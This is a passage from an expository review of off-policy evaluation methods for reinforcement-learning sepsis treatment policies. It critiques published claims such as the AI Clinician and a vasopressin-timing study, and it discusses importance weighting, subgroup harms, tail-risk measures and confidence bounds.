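Fitted Q evaluation takes a lot of computation because each policy needs its own series of regressions. Evaluating 96 policies with 20 rounds each takes 1,920 model fits. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the behaviour policy for all the candidates, so Tang and Wiens used it to cut the list to 24 and then applied fitted Q evaluation to those, which takes 480 fits. Regret was no higher than with fitted Q evaluation on all 96. With only 500 validation trajectories, however, the two-stage method did worse, probably because the noisy first stage discarded good policies.

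These correlations probably overstate how well the estimators would rank policies in practice. Random treatment provided good overlap, and the simulation had no unrecorded confounders. The candidates also included policies trained for a single round, and it is easier to rank poor policies below good ones than to order several good ones. Regret rose slightly when the recorded treatments came from a nearly optimal policy instead of being random.

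### Random treatment ahead of clinicians

In hospital data nobody knows the true ranking of policies, but some rankings are hard to believe. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ten policies on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Four came from reinforcement learning, one imitated clinicians, and five were simple rules, such as random treatment, no drugs, or the maximum dose of everything. Combining the ten policies with nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds gave 17,550 evaluations. Five of the measures estimate value, and the other four measure agreement with the clinicians' doses.

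One reward used NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to detect deterioration. It subtracted a rescaled version of the score at each step and a further 1 for death. The clinicians' recorded return was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gave random treatment −3.84, which was better than the clinicians and better than three of the four reinforcement learning methods. The doubly robust estimator ranked the maximum dose second of the ten. The other two rewards produced similar oddities on the full test set:

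| Reward | Clinicians' return | Random treatment, weighted estimate | First by weighted estimate | First by doubly robust estimate | Maximum dose, weighted and doubly robust ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 and death | −4.39 | −3.84 | "Weight" rule (−3.78) | Deep Q-network | 9th and 2nd |
| Survival +100, death −100 | 61.54 | 86.80 | Conservative Q-learning (89.37) | Deep Q-network | 10th and 2nd |
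| Organ failure, lactate and survival | 9.47 | 16.26 | "Weight" rule (16.43) | Deep Q-network | 10th and 2nd |

The "weight" rule is another of the simple baselines, and a deep Q-network is a neural-network version of Q-learning.

Which policy ranks best should not depend on the estimator, since both estimators are supposed to measure the same quantity. It can legitimately depend on the reward, which defines what the policies are meant to achieve. With the NEWS2 reward, however, a policy could gain by shortening stays through early death. Before discounting, a patient who survives 18 steps with a rescaled score of 0.3 gets −5.4, while one who dies after three steps with a score of 0.6 gets −2.8.

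The policy of giving no drugs, an alternating rule and two of the learned policies all had the same weighted estimate, 84.29. If the discount was 0.99 per step, this is the survival reward of 100 discounted over an 18-step record (100 × 0.99¹⁷). No record could be longer than 18 steps, because the data covered at most 72 hours in four-hour blocks. Apparently almost all the weight fell on one or more patients who survived to the end of such a record, so deaths barely affected these estimates.

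The doubly robust estimates are no more believable. On the same scale, they ranged from −0.95 to −0.35 across the ten policies, which would mean that about half of patients die whatever the treatment. The clinicians' value of 61.54 corresponds to far fewer deaths.

Small changes to the weighted estimator also affected the results. When Luo and colleagues averaged it over resampled sets of patients, the "weight" rule fell from first to fifth under the NEWS2 reward, and the estimated value of random treatment fell to −4.40, almost level with the clinicians'. Recalibrating the behaviour model increased the largest importance ratios, and some simple rules still scored higher than the clinicians under every reward.

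Five value estimators, 13 patient groups and three rewards allow 195 comparisons, so a researcher who chose the combination after seeing the results could make many different policies look best. Luo and colleagues also found that conservative Q-learning beat the imitation policy in one group of rapidly improving patients, and they take this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help to individualise treatment. But they picked this group from 12 after seeing the results, so the apparent benefit is probably too large, for the same reason as the winner's estimate among 20 policies.

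### The risk in a shortlist

Where trials are possible, analysts can use retrospective estimates to shortlist a few policies and then test them directly. The worst policy on the shortlist matters too, because people will be exposed to it during the trial. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual measures of an estimator's quality can miss this risk. In its example, one estimator undervalues some good policies and another overvalues some bad ones. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret of zero, but the second puts worse policies in its top three.

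They propose a measure borrowed from finance, where the Sharpe ratio compares an investment's return with its risk. For a shortlist of k policies,

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{highest true value on the shortlist} - V(\pi_b)}{\text{standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist}}$$

They compared estimators on seven simulated control tasks, with ten trials per task. The best estimator by this ratio, calculated for a shortlist of five, differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, from the best by mean squared error in 42, and from the best by regret in 59.

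Disagreement doesn't show that the new measure is the better guide. The new measure is also flawed because its standard deviation counts an unusually good policy as risk. Suppose clinicians achieve 79% survival, one shortlist contains policies with 80%, 81% and 82%, and another has 80%, 81% and 90%. The first shortlist scores 3.7 and the second only 2.4. The true value of the worst policy on the list would be a more direct measure of patient safety. Both measures need true values, so they can compare estimators in simulations but can't assess a shortlist drawn from hospital records.

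### Choosing the evaluator's own settings

Fitted Q evaluation gives different estimates depending on the choice of network, learning rate and amount of training. Analysts use the evaluation method to tune the learning algorithm, but the evaluation method needs tuning as well, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. Analysts who resolve this by reporting the setting with the most favourable result add another round of selection.

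It seems natural to choose the Q function with the smallest squared prediction error on held-out steps, where the error is

$$\delta = Q(s, a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a')$$

This can favour the wrong function. Suppose patients look alike on admission, but half then improve and survive, and half worsen and die. Without discounting, the correct survival predictions are 50% on admission, 100% after improvement and 0% after worsening. A wrong function predicts 60%, 80% and 30%. The squared errors add up to 0.25 per patient for the correct function and 0.13 for the wrong one, although the wrong one overstates survival on admission by ten percentage points. Squaring penalises the correct function for variation in what happens to patients.

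Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid squaring the error. Their LSTD-Tournament multiplies each candidate's δ by the values of every candidate in turn and averages each product over the held-out steps. A candidate's score is its largest average in absolute value, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. For the correct function, δ averages zero in every state, so all the products average zero too. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one 0.075 per patient. The method's guarantee assumes that one candidate is correct, that the records cover what the policy does, and that the held-out data are independent. The guarantee weakens when candidates are nearly identical, as they often are when they differ only in a setting.

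In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) instead multiply δ by the differences between candidates and subtract a penalty that allows for all the candidates being wrong. Their guarantee compares the chosen function with the best candidate, and near-identical candidates don't weaken it. The simplest version still needs a condition on how the policy's future states relate to the recorded ones. Another version replaces that condition with estimated state weights, which have their own errors. The simplest version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on a simulated hopping robot, and the two performed about equally well on the DeepOPE benchmark.

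Both methods choose a value function for one fixed policy, so an analyst who then compares 20 policies still overestimates the winner's value. They can also detect only errors that show up in the records. In the second hypothetical hospital, neither tournament could distinguish a value function that predicts 40% mortality for untreated severe patients from an otherwise identical one that predicts the correct 80%.

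## Published claims that learned sepsis treatment beats clinicians

The evaluation that made the AI Clinician famous used weighted importance sampling, a softened policy and a choice among 500 candidates. Each of these can distort an estimate, and readers can roughly check how much they did so here from the published numbers.

### From hospital records to a published value

Komorowski and colleagues trained the program on a random 80% of their 17,083 Boston admissions and used the other 20% to choose between versions of it. They ran the final test on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. In both databases, they described each patient with 48 variables over at most 18 four-hour steps (72 hours).

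They built each of the 500 candidates from a fresh random split of the Boston records. They clustered the training patients' measurements into 750 states and counted how often each of the 25 treatments led from one state to another. They discarded transitions seen fewer than five times, so the program could recommend only treatments that clinicians had used fairly often in that state. They then used policy iteration, a standard algorithm, to find the treatment with the highest expected return in each state. The only reward was +100 for survival or −100 for death at the end of the record, and the discount factor γ was 0.99.

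The researchers also excluded patients who died within 24 hours of the end of their records if clinicians had just stopped their vasopressors. They treated these cases as withdrawals of care, in which clinicians were no longer trying to save the patient. The exclusion is sensible when care really was withdrawn, but it could also remove deaths that followed a mistaken decision to stop the drug.

For the evaluation, the researchers softened the policy so that it took the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other treatments 1% of the time. They selected the candidate policy with the highest lower 95% confidence bound on its estimated value, then scored it on the second database, where the outcome was death in hospital instead of death within 90 days. Across 2,000 bootstrap samples (datasets made by redrawing patients at random), the median value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician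 and 56.9 for the clinicians. The published ranges, 84.3–87.7 and 54.7–58.8, cover the middle half of the bootstrap estimates, so they are narrower than 95% intervals. On average, the program recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and under its recommendations patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

### What a value of 84.5 implies

Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%. Without discounting, the clinicians' value would have been 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. Discounting reduced it to 56.9, which is 0.847 times as large and fits an average stay of 17 or 18 steps. If the same factor applies to the AI Clinician, a policy under which nobody died would score 84.7, so a value of 84.5 implies mortality of about 0.1%. Shorter stays would change this figure somewhat, but even with no discounting, 84.5 would mean just under 8% mortality, less than half the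 observed rate.

The spread of the estimates suggests what went wrong. The lower quartile, 84.3, is exactly the discounted return of a patient who survives an 18-step stay (100 × 0.99¹⁷). As a further check, Komorowski and colleagues moved slow laboratory results four hours later, because clinicians would not have seen them immediately. The median and lower quartile then both became 85.1, and the upper quartile became 86.0. These are the returns of patients who survive 17-step and 16-step stays, respectively.

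Weighted estimates take such values when nearly all the weight falls on one survivor, or on a few whose stays were equally long. The paper's main text and methods give no effective sample size, so this concentration of weight is an inference, but it would explain both the near-absence of deaths and the narrow range. Bootstrapping doesn't help much, because if the patients who died have almost no weight in the original data, they will have almost none in the resampled data either.

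The estimate also depended on how the researchers modelled clinicians' behaviour. They kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated that behaviour using 500 different clusterings of the patients. The AI policy's lower 95% bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of these runs. In the other third, roughly, regrouping the patients removed the clear advantage.

Wighton announced the results for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The paper had concluded that the value of the program's treatment was on average reliably higher than that of clinicians. Wighton instead wrote that the program made more reliable decisions than doctors and matched or beat the doctor's decision 98% of the time. Weighted importance sampling scores whole stays, so it can't show how often an individual decision was better. Wighton also quoted Anthony Gordon,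 a senior author, as saying that the program had learned from 100,000 patients. It had learned from 13,666, and most of the rest served only to test it.

### A critique and a reply

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) reports that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues attributed this odd result to importance sampling, which ignores difficult cases where the program and the clinicians disagree, and to a cohort in which about two-thirds of patients never received vasopressors.

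In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug estimate is based only on the healthiest patients and so can't be compared with the others. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate doesn't have the same fault, because the program recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave.

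A bias towards untreated patients need not produce a program that withholds treatment, so the reply's argument fails. Suppose a policy gives everyone a low dose of vasopressor, while clinicians give low doses to some mild patients and high doses to every severe one. The policy treats more patients than the clinicians do, but only mild patients match it, so its estimate leaves out everyone who was severely ill. The reply doesn't include the severity of the patients with the most weight in the estimate, which would have been the useful evidence.

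The critique wrongly describes importance weights as highest where a matching action led to a good outcome, and as part of the program's training. The weights depend only on the actions, and the researchers used them to evaluate and select policies the program had already learned from the fitted model.

Jeter and colleagues also reran the method on 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, using one-hour steps. Mortality in this group was 40%, which they equated to a value of 15–20. Their best learned policy had an estimated value of 40. They then plotted this policy's recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for long periods, and the policy recommended no treatment.

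The reply objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little. It added that the clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, so the case was probably unusual. These are good reasons not to treat the case as evidence about the AI Clinician, but it is still a worrying example of what a highly scored policy can recommend. It is also consistent with the findings of Gottesman and colleagues, whose own learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

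Jeter and colleagues also objected that four-hour windows can make it look as if clinicians gave vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The reply accepted that the windows were coarse and called them a compromise given the available data.

The critics also asked for evidence that the fitted model described patients well. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47% against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps against 14.42. This match is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a model built by counting transitions will reproduce the average mortality and length of stay in its source data even if its states hide important differences between patients. The match also doesn't show what would happen under other treatment.

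The reply reported that clinicians chose the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, as evidence that the program avoids rare treatments. That offers some protection against bizarre advice but does little for the evaluation, because a patient's treatment has to keep matching the recommendations from one step to the next. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time at each step, one patient in 8,000 would match for three steps.

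The critique was partly wrong about the second database. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of its patients had sepsis, which would be absurd, but they had left more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection out of the denominator. Including them gives 10.4%. They were also concerned that hospitals qualified with an average of six drug records a day, which could all fall in the same few hours. The reply defended excluding hospitals with poor records but didn't address this concern.

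The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include blood pressure, so that the program would learn why clinicians give these drugs. The reply argued that treatments can improve short-term measurements but worsen survival, and that survival is what matters to patients. Survival is a reasonable goal, but a reward that comes only at the end makes evaluation harder.

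Jeter and colleagues warned that acting on the paper's claims could greatly harm patients. According to the reply, the program was nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients and needed prospective testing first.

### The U-shaped mortality plot

As a second kind of evidence, the researchers plotted mortality against the average gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the program recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was near zero and rose on both sides, which made departing from the program's advice look dangerous.

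A useless policy can produce the same shape. Suppose fluids have no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill, and 5% of them die. Clinicians and the policy both give these patients almost no fluid. The other 200 are severely ill, and 40% of them die. Clinicians give half of the severely ill patients 1,000 mL and the rest nothing, while the policy picks one of those two doses at random for each patient, with equal probability.

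| Dose given minus dose recommended | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 mL | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| About 0 | 900 | 80 | 8.9% |
| +1,000 mL | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The clinician's dose and the policy's recommended dose can differ greatly only if at least one of them is large. In this example, only severe patients are candidates for large doses, so only they can be far from the centre of the plot.

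Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real sepsis records. They drew the plot for a learned policy, one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated. All three produced the U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. For the policy that never treated, the gap is the dose the patient received, so the plot shows only that sicker patients get more drugs.

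The random policy produces nearly the same plot because of how researchers group the doses. One option is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the nonzero doses clinicians gave. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every group except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. A random policy therefore usually recommends a dose near zero. The AI Clinician used the same kind of grouping. Three of its five fluid options were at or below 180 mL per four hours, while the plot extended to 1,200 mL.

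Equal-width dose groups would reduce this effect but would leave very few patients in the higher-dose groups. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding the plot.

Another flaw, according to the reply, is that a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. Komorowski and colleagues therefore added a plot of each patient's total absolute gap. This stops errors from cancelling, but it doesn't adjust for severity, and the total tends to grow with length of stay.

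### Evidence since the AI Clinician

The later study of the AI Clinician measured how the system's recommendations and explanations affect what doctors prescribe. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* also studies physicians' responses to a sepsis model. It first compares the model with clinicians by weighted importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, with a reward that combines survival and changes in organ failure. Neither the doctors' responses nor the importance-sampling estimate shows what happens to patients treated on a model's advice. None of the prospective trials that Frost and colleagues found concerned sepsis.

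Trials of the program's general approach of less fluid and more vasopressor offer an indirect comparison. In a randomised trial of early vasopressors against fluids, described in a specialist's comments on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, more patients in the vasopressor group had died by days 28 and 90, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 2019 reply cites another trial in which earlier norepinephrine, a vasopressor, improved control of shock. Neither trial tested individualised doses, so they can't refute the claims for the AI Clinician, but they give no reason to expect sepsis deaths to almost disappear.

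### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower decision of whether to add a second drug, vasopressin, to norepinephrine, which patients with septic shock usually receive first. They trained a program on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to make this decision each hour. They evaluated the resulting rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

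In the external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose (median 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37). The rule's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points above the clinicians' (95% interval 15–52). Among the 628 California patients, the estimated gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

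According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an independent appraisal, death subtracted 20 points, each hour of survival added one, and improvements in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose added a few more. A patient who left for an ordinary ward after 24 hours would therefore score the same as one who died after 44 hours.

About 41% of the external patients died, so preventing every death would have reduced penalties by an average of only about eight points. Most of a 31-point gain must come from somewhere else. Longer records are one possibility, since they accumulate more hourly points. A record ended when the patient recovered from shock or left intensive care. The study reports a gain of 29 for the mortality component, but this can't mean 29 fewer deaths per hundred patients. The five components add up to 149, so they are presumably on a different scale from the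 total.

Overlap between the rule and clinicians' practice was also poor. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians also started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line notes that the learning algorithm had no penalty for choosing untried actions. It also notes that the researchers don't report how accurately they modelled clinicians' behaviour or how many weights they truncated in the mortality analysis.

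The rule may recommend vasopressin so often partly because it could not recommend any other treatment. Gottesman and colleagues saw this with an agent that controlled only intubation. It recommended intubation much more often than clinicians did, apparently because it could identify patients who needed more care but had no other way to provide it. When they let the agent choose fluids and vasopressors too, the excess disappeared.

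The better-known result from the vasopressin study is a mortality comparison. In each hour, the researchers checked whether care agreed with the rule, then adjusted for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73–0.91). This is more relevant than a reward score, but it is still an association, and it was sensitive to the researchers' choices:

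| Change to the analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main external analysis | 0.81 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added (Pittsburgh data) | 0.87 | 0.75–1.01 |
| γ reduced from 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79–1.11 |

The association was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or when every component of the reward had equal weight. Some of these changes produce a different rule, so they don't directly contradict the main result. Still, these results make it hard to say that the data identified one best time to start the drug.

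The reported E-value is 1.46. The same calculation gives about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, so a fairly weak hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe this factor as one that raises both agreement with the rule and mortality, but such a factor would hide a benefit. To create a false benefit, a factor would have to make agreement more likely and death less likely, or agreement less likely and death more likely.

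They also ran two tests that should find no effect if the analysis is sound. One used death in odd-numbered versus even-numbered hours as the outcome. Severity raises the risk of death in both, so this test would probably miss confounding by severity. The other evaluated starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock for everyone, but this might have a real effect. Passing these tests therefore provides only slight reassurance.

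*ABC’S of AI* advises caution, comparing the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, where the relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87–1.04). If an hourly odds ratio of 0.81 were causal and applied throughout the stay, mortality would fall from 41% to about 34%, a relative risk of 0.85. The trials didn't test this rule, and better timing could in principle reduce mortality more than giving the drug to everyone in a trial group. But Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes differences in survival to how sick patients were when they started the drug, and the analysis had to remove that confounding.

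The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes an association as causal. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted in the article, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

The study gives a reason to test earlier vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial that compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min with starting it at 0.4. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. The trial can show whether a lower threshold helps, but it doesn't test the learned rule. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin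 in Septic Shock* still calls the best time to start vasopressin uncertain.

### An estimate worth 50 patients

An August 2026 study of MIMIC-IV records reported value estimates of 50.8 and 46.8 for learned treatment, compared with 38.2 for clinicians, with an effective sample size of 50.1. If these values are on the usual ±100 scale without discounting, they correspond to mortality of 25% and 27% for learned treatment and 31% for clinicians. These rates are plausible, unlike the near-zero mortality implied for the AI Clinician.

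But on that scale, 50 equally weighted patients give a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could easily produce the apparent gains of 12.6 and 8.6 points. By the 10% threshold that Rhee cites, an effective sample size of 50.1 would be adequate only for a test set of about 500 patients or fewer.

The August study's effective sample is still far larger than the one in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. In that paper, a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500 for one learned policy, so an importance-weighted estimate of the policy's value would be little more than that patient's outcome. A larger effective sample would make the August study's comparison more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the patients whose care matched the learned treatment were simply less ill.

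## Overstated and understated safety

Even an exact estimate of a policy's value would give only its average result. A policy can raise the average while seriously harming some patients, and the records may contain too few relevant cases to reveal that harm.

### Rare harms in small samples

In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, about 25 test patients received care that matched the learned policy throughout. Suppose none of them suffered serious harm, such as a dangerous heart rhythm. If they were a random sample of people treated under the policy, and the true rate of harm were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)²⁵, which is 5% when p is 11.3%. Seeing no harm in 25 patients is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one patient in nine.

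Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 matching patients without a case. In the earlier example, where clinicians agree with the policy 70% of the time over 13 steps, a hospital would need about 31,000 patients to get that many matches. The 25 patients who did match also weren't a random sample. Their stays were much shorter than the cohort's average, so they had less time to come to harm.

### Patients hidden by the average

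Suppose a policy cuts mortality from 20% to 16% among 900 patients without diabetes but raises it from 20% to 35% among 100 patients with diabetes. Overall mortality falls from 20% to 17.9%, so the policy looks like an improvement. With 3,855 test patients and the same 13-step stays, only about four patients with diabetes would have received treatment that matched the policy. Even if all four survived, a true mortality of 50% among patients with diabetes treated this way would remain plausible.

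*Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* demonstrates the problem with a new treatment policy in a sepsis simulator. The policy used ventilators more and vasopressors less than the simulated clinicians did. It was better on average but worse for patients with diabetes.

The paper's method uses a decision tree to find such groups, dividing patients by their condition on admission. Each split is meant to improve the estimate of the difference between the two policies. Importance-weighted estimates are so noisy that an ordinary tree keeps splitting on chance differences, so the method replaces each group's sample variance with a more stable upper limit based on the effective sample size, and favours groups whose benefit or harm exceeds, with confidence, a margin that a clinician can set. A separate set of records supplies the final estimates. With 13-step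 trajectories, the tree found four groups on average, compared with 26 without the two changes. It identified patients with diabetes and a raised heart rate as likely to be harmed.

The same method divided 14,971 real sepsis patients into five groups. The policy under test was designed to stay close to clinicians' practice. It had a higher estimated value overall, but one group seemed to get no benefit and another might have been harmed. A second policy, which gave vasopressors more often, appeared harmful in three groups, all with severe organ failure. An intensive care specialist found this plausible, but confounding would produce the same pattern, because the patients who receive vasopressors in a very sick group are probably the sickest in it. According to the paper, noise in the weights affects both how the method forms the groups and how it estimates their results.

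*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* compares subgroups of patients defined by how often the model found at least four plausible treatment plans, or plans with widely different doses. This can show whether the estimated gain persists where treatment is debatable, but it isn't designed to find unusually vulnerable patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that advice can be better on average but wrong for a particular patient, and that doctors may get no explanation to help them recognise such cases.

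### Harms missing from the reward

An evaluation can count only the outcomes in its reward. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an agent with rewards for survival, less organ failure and lower lactate. Nothing in the reward discouraged sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. They then counted the patients whose dose would jump between zero and the highest level in a single step:

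| Policy | Patients with the largest jump, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) |
| Learned policy, modified to avoid jumps | 170 (7.9%) |

The learned policy still had a higher estimated value than the modified one, so anyone choosing by value alone would have picked the policy with more than four times as many patients exposed to these jumps. The counts show what a policy would recommend for real patients, without relying on importance weights or a value model. However, they follow each patient's recorded course, so they would probably differ if the policy were in control and its doses affected the patient's condition.

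Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, similarly checked the AI Clinician for four hazards they had defined, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points, and the program would have made one at 20,079, a reduction of less than 7%. Yet the program's estimated value was 99.5, compared with 0 for the clinicians. On an undiscounted ±100 scale, those values would mean mortality of almost zero under the program and 50% under the clinicians, neither of which is believable.

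Adding a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision produced a policy with 18,929 such decisions and an estimated value of 90. The new score also includes the penalties, so the lower value doesn't necessarily mean that more patients would die. One penalty for every three patients would account for the whole difference. Some of the decisions counted as hazardous may have been deliberate, since certain brain injuries call for unusually high blood pressure.

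### Estimating the worst outcomes

Some methods estimate the worst results a policy produces instead of its average. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return among the worst fraction τ of cases. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) defines it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \max_b \left(b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(b-G,\,0)\right]\right)$$

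where G is the return. Suppose one policy gives every patient a recovery score of 70, while another gives 95% of patients a score of 80 and the rest 0. The second has the higher average, 76, but its worst tenth of patients average only 40.

A driving simulation in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how this happens in training. An algorithm that maximised average return learned to accelerate at full power despite a small chance of a penalty. It had the highest average return and the lowest CVaR. Another algorithm aimed to maximise CVaR but assumed that returns followed a bell curve, so it underestimated the risk and also learned to use full power. Only the algorithm that learned the whole distribution of returns stayed below the speed at which penalties began.

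An analyst can estimate the distribution of returns from old records by applying importance weights to the share of patients whose return falls below each possible level. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) does this for single decisions, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends it to sequences, with tests that include a blood glucose simulator. The analyst can then calculate CVaR or another risk measure from the estimated distribution.

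Tail estimates need even more data than averages. In *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, the error bound is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the fraction of patients in the tail, so it is 20 times larger for the worst 5% of patients than for the average. If 37 patients match a policy, the worst 5% is about two people. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) reduce the data needed by directing new simulation runs to the parts of a process that matter most for the tail, but a hospital can't generate new cases from its archive.

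CVaR also adds little when the only outcome is survival. If mortality is 18% under one policy and 21% under another, everyone in the worst tenth dies under both, so CVaR for that tenth is the same. CVaR doesn't identify the patients in the tail either, so it would stay the same if a policy saved some patients but caused an equal number of others to die.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a range for one new patient's return. A 90% range contains the return at least 90% of the time if the weights are exact. When the weights are estimated, the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on their error, which an analyst of hospital records doesn't know.

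### Bounds that almost no policy can pass

A cautious analyst might accept a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its value exceeds the clinicians' value. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the largest possible weight is b, so each weighted return lies between 0 and b. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi_e) \ge \hat{V}_{IS} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

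With 3,855 patients, a largest weight of 103 and 95% confidence, the margin is

$$103 \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 3{,}855}} \approx 2.0$$

Even if every patient would survive under the policy and the estimate were exactly 1, the lower bound would be about −1, which adds no information because the value can't be below 0. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would take about 6.4 million patients.

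Other calculations give very different bounds for the same data, in which 37 patients match the policy and all 37 survive:

| Method | Lower 95% bound on survival |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | Below 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance | 33% |
| Normal approximation | 73% |
| Exact calculation from the 37 matching patients | 92% |

Only the last bound exceeds the clinicians' survival of about 79%. Its exact calculation is valid here because all the matching patients have the same weight, which makes their outcomes a random sample of those under the policy. The calculation no longer applies when the weights are unequal. The other three bounds treat the number of matches as a source of uncertainty about the policy's value.

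*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tightens the lower bound on a policy's value when very large importance weights are possible but rare. The method caps each weighted return at a threshold c before applying the empirical Bernstein inequality. If returns are never negative, capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound.

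In a test on 100,000 simulated trajectories of a car climbing a hill, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, and the new method gave 0.154. In a simulation of online advertising, the new policy's true click rate was about 12% higher than the old one's, but showing any improvement at 95% confidence still took two million trajectories.

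The method assumes that trajectories are independent and that the analyst knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A website can record these probabilities because its software chooses the advertisements. The lower bound remains valid when overlap is missing, but it is useful only if the return measures something good, such as survival.

Analysts often accept weaker guarantees to get tighter bounds. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so normal approximations are common. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples trajectories and fits a model of the environment to each sample, which needs less data but gives only approximate bounds. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds the highest and lowest values among Q functions consistent with the data, assuming that the true function is smooth enough. *Confident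 Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) derives bounds for estimates with rescaled importance weights.

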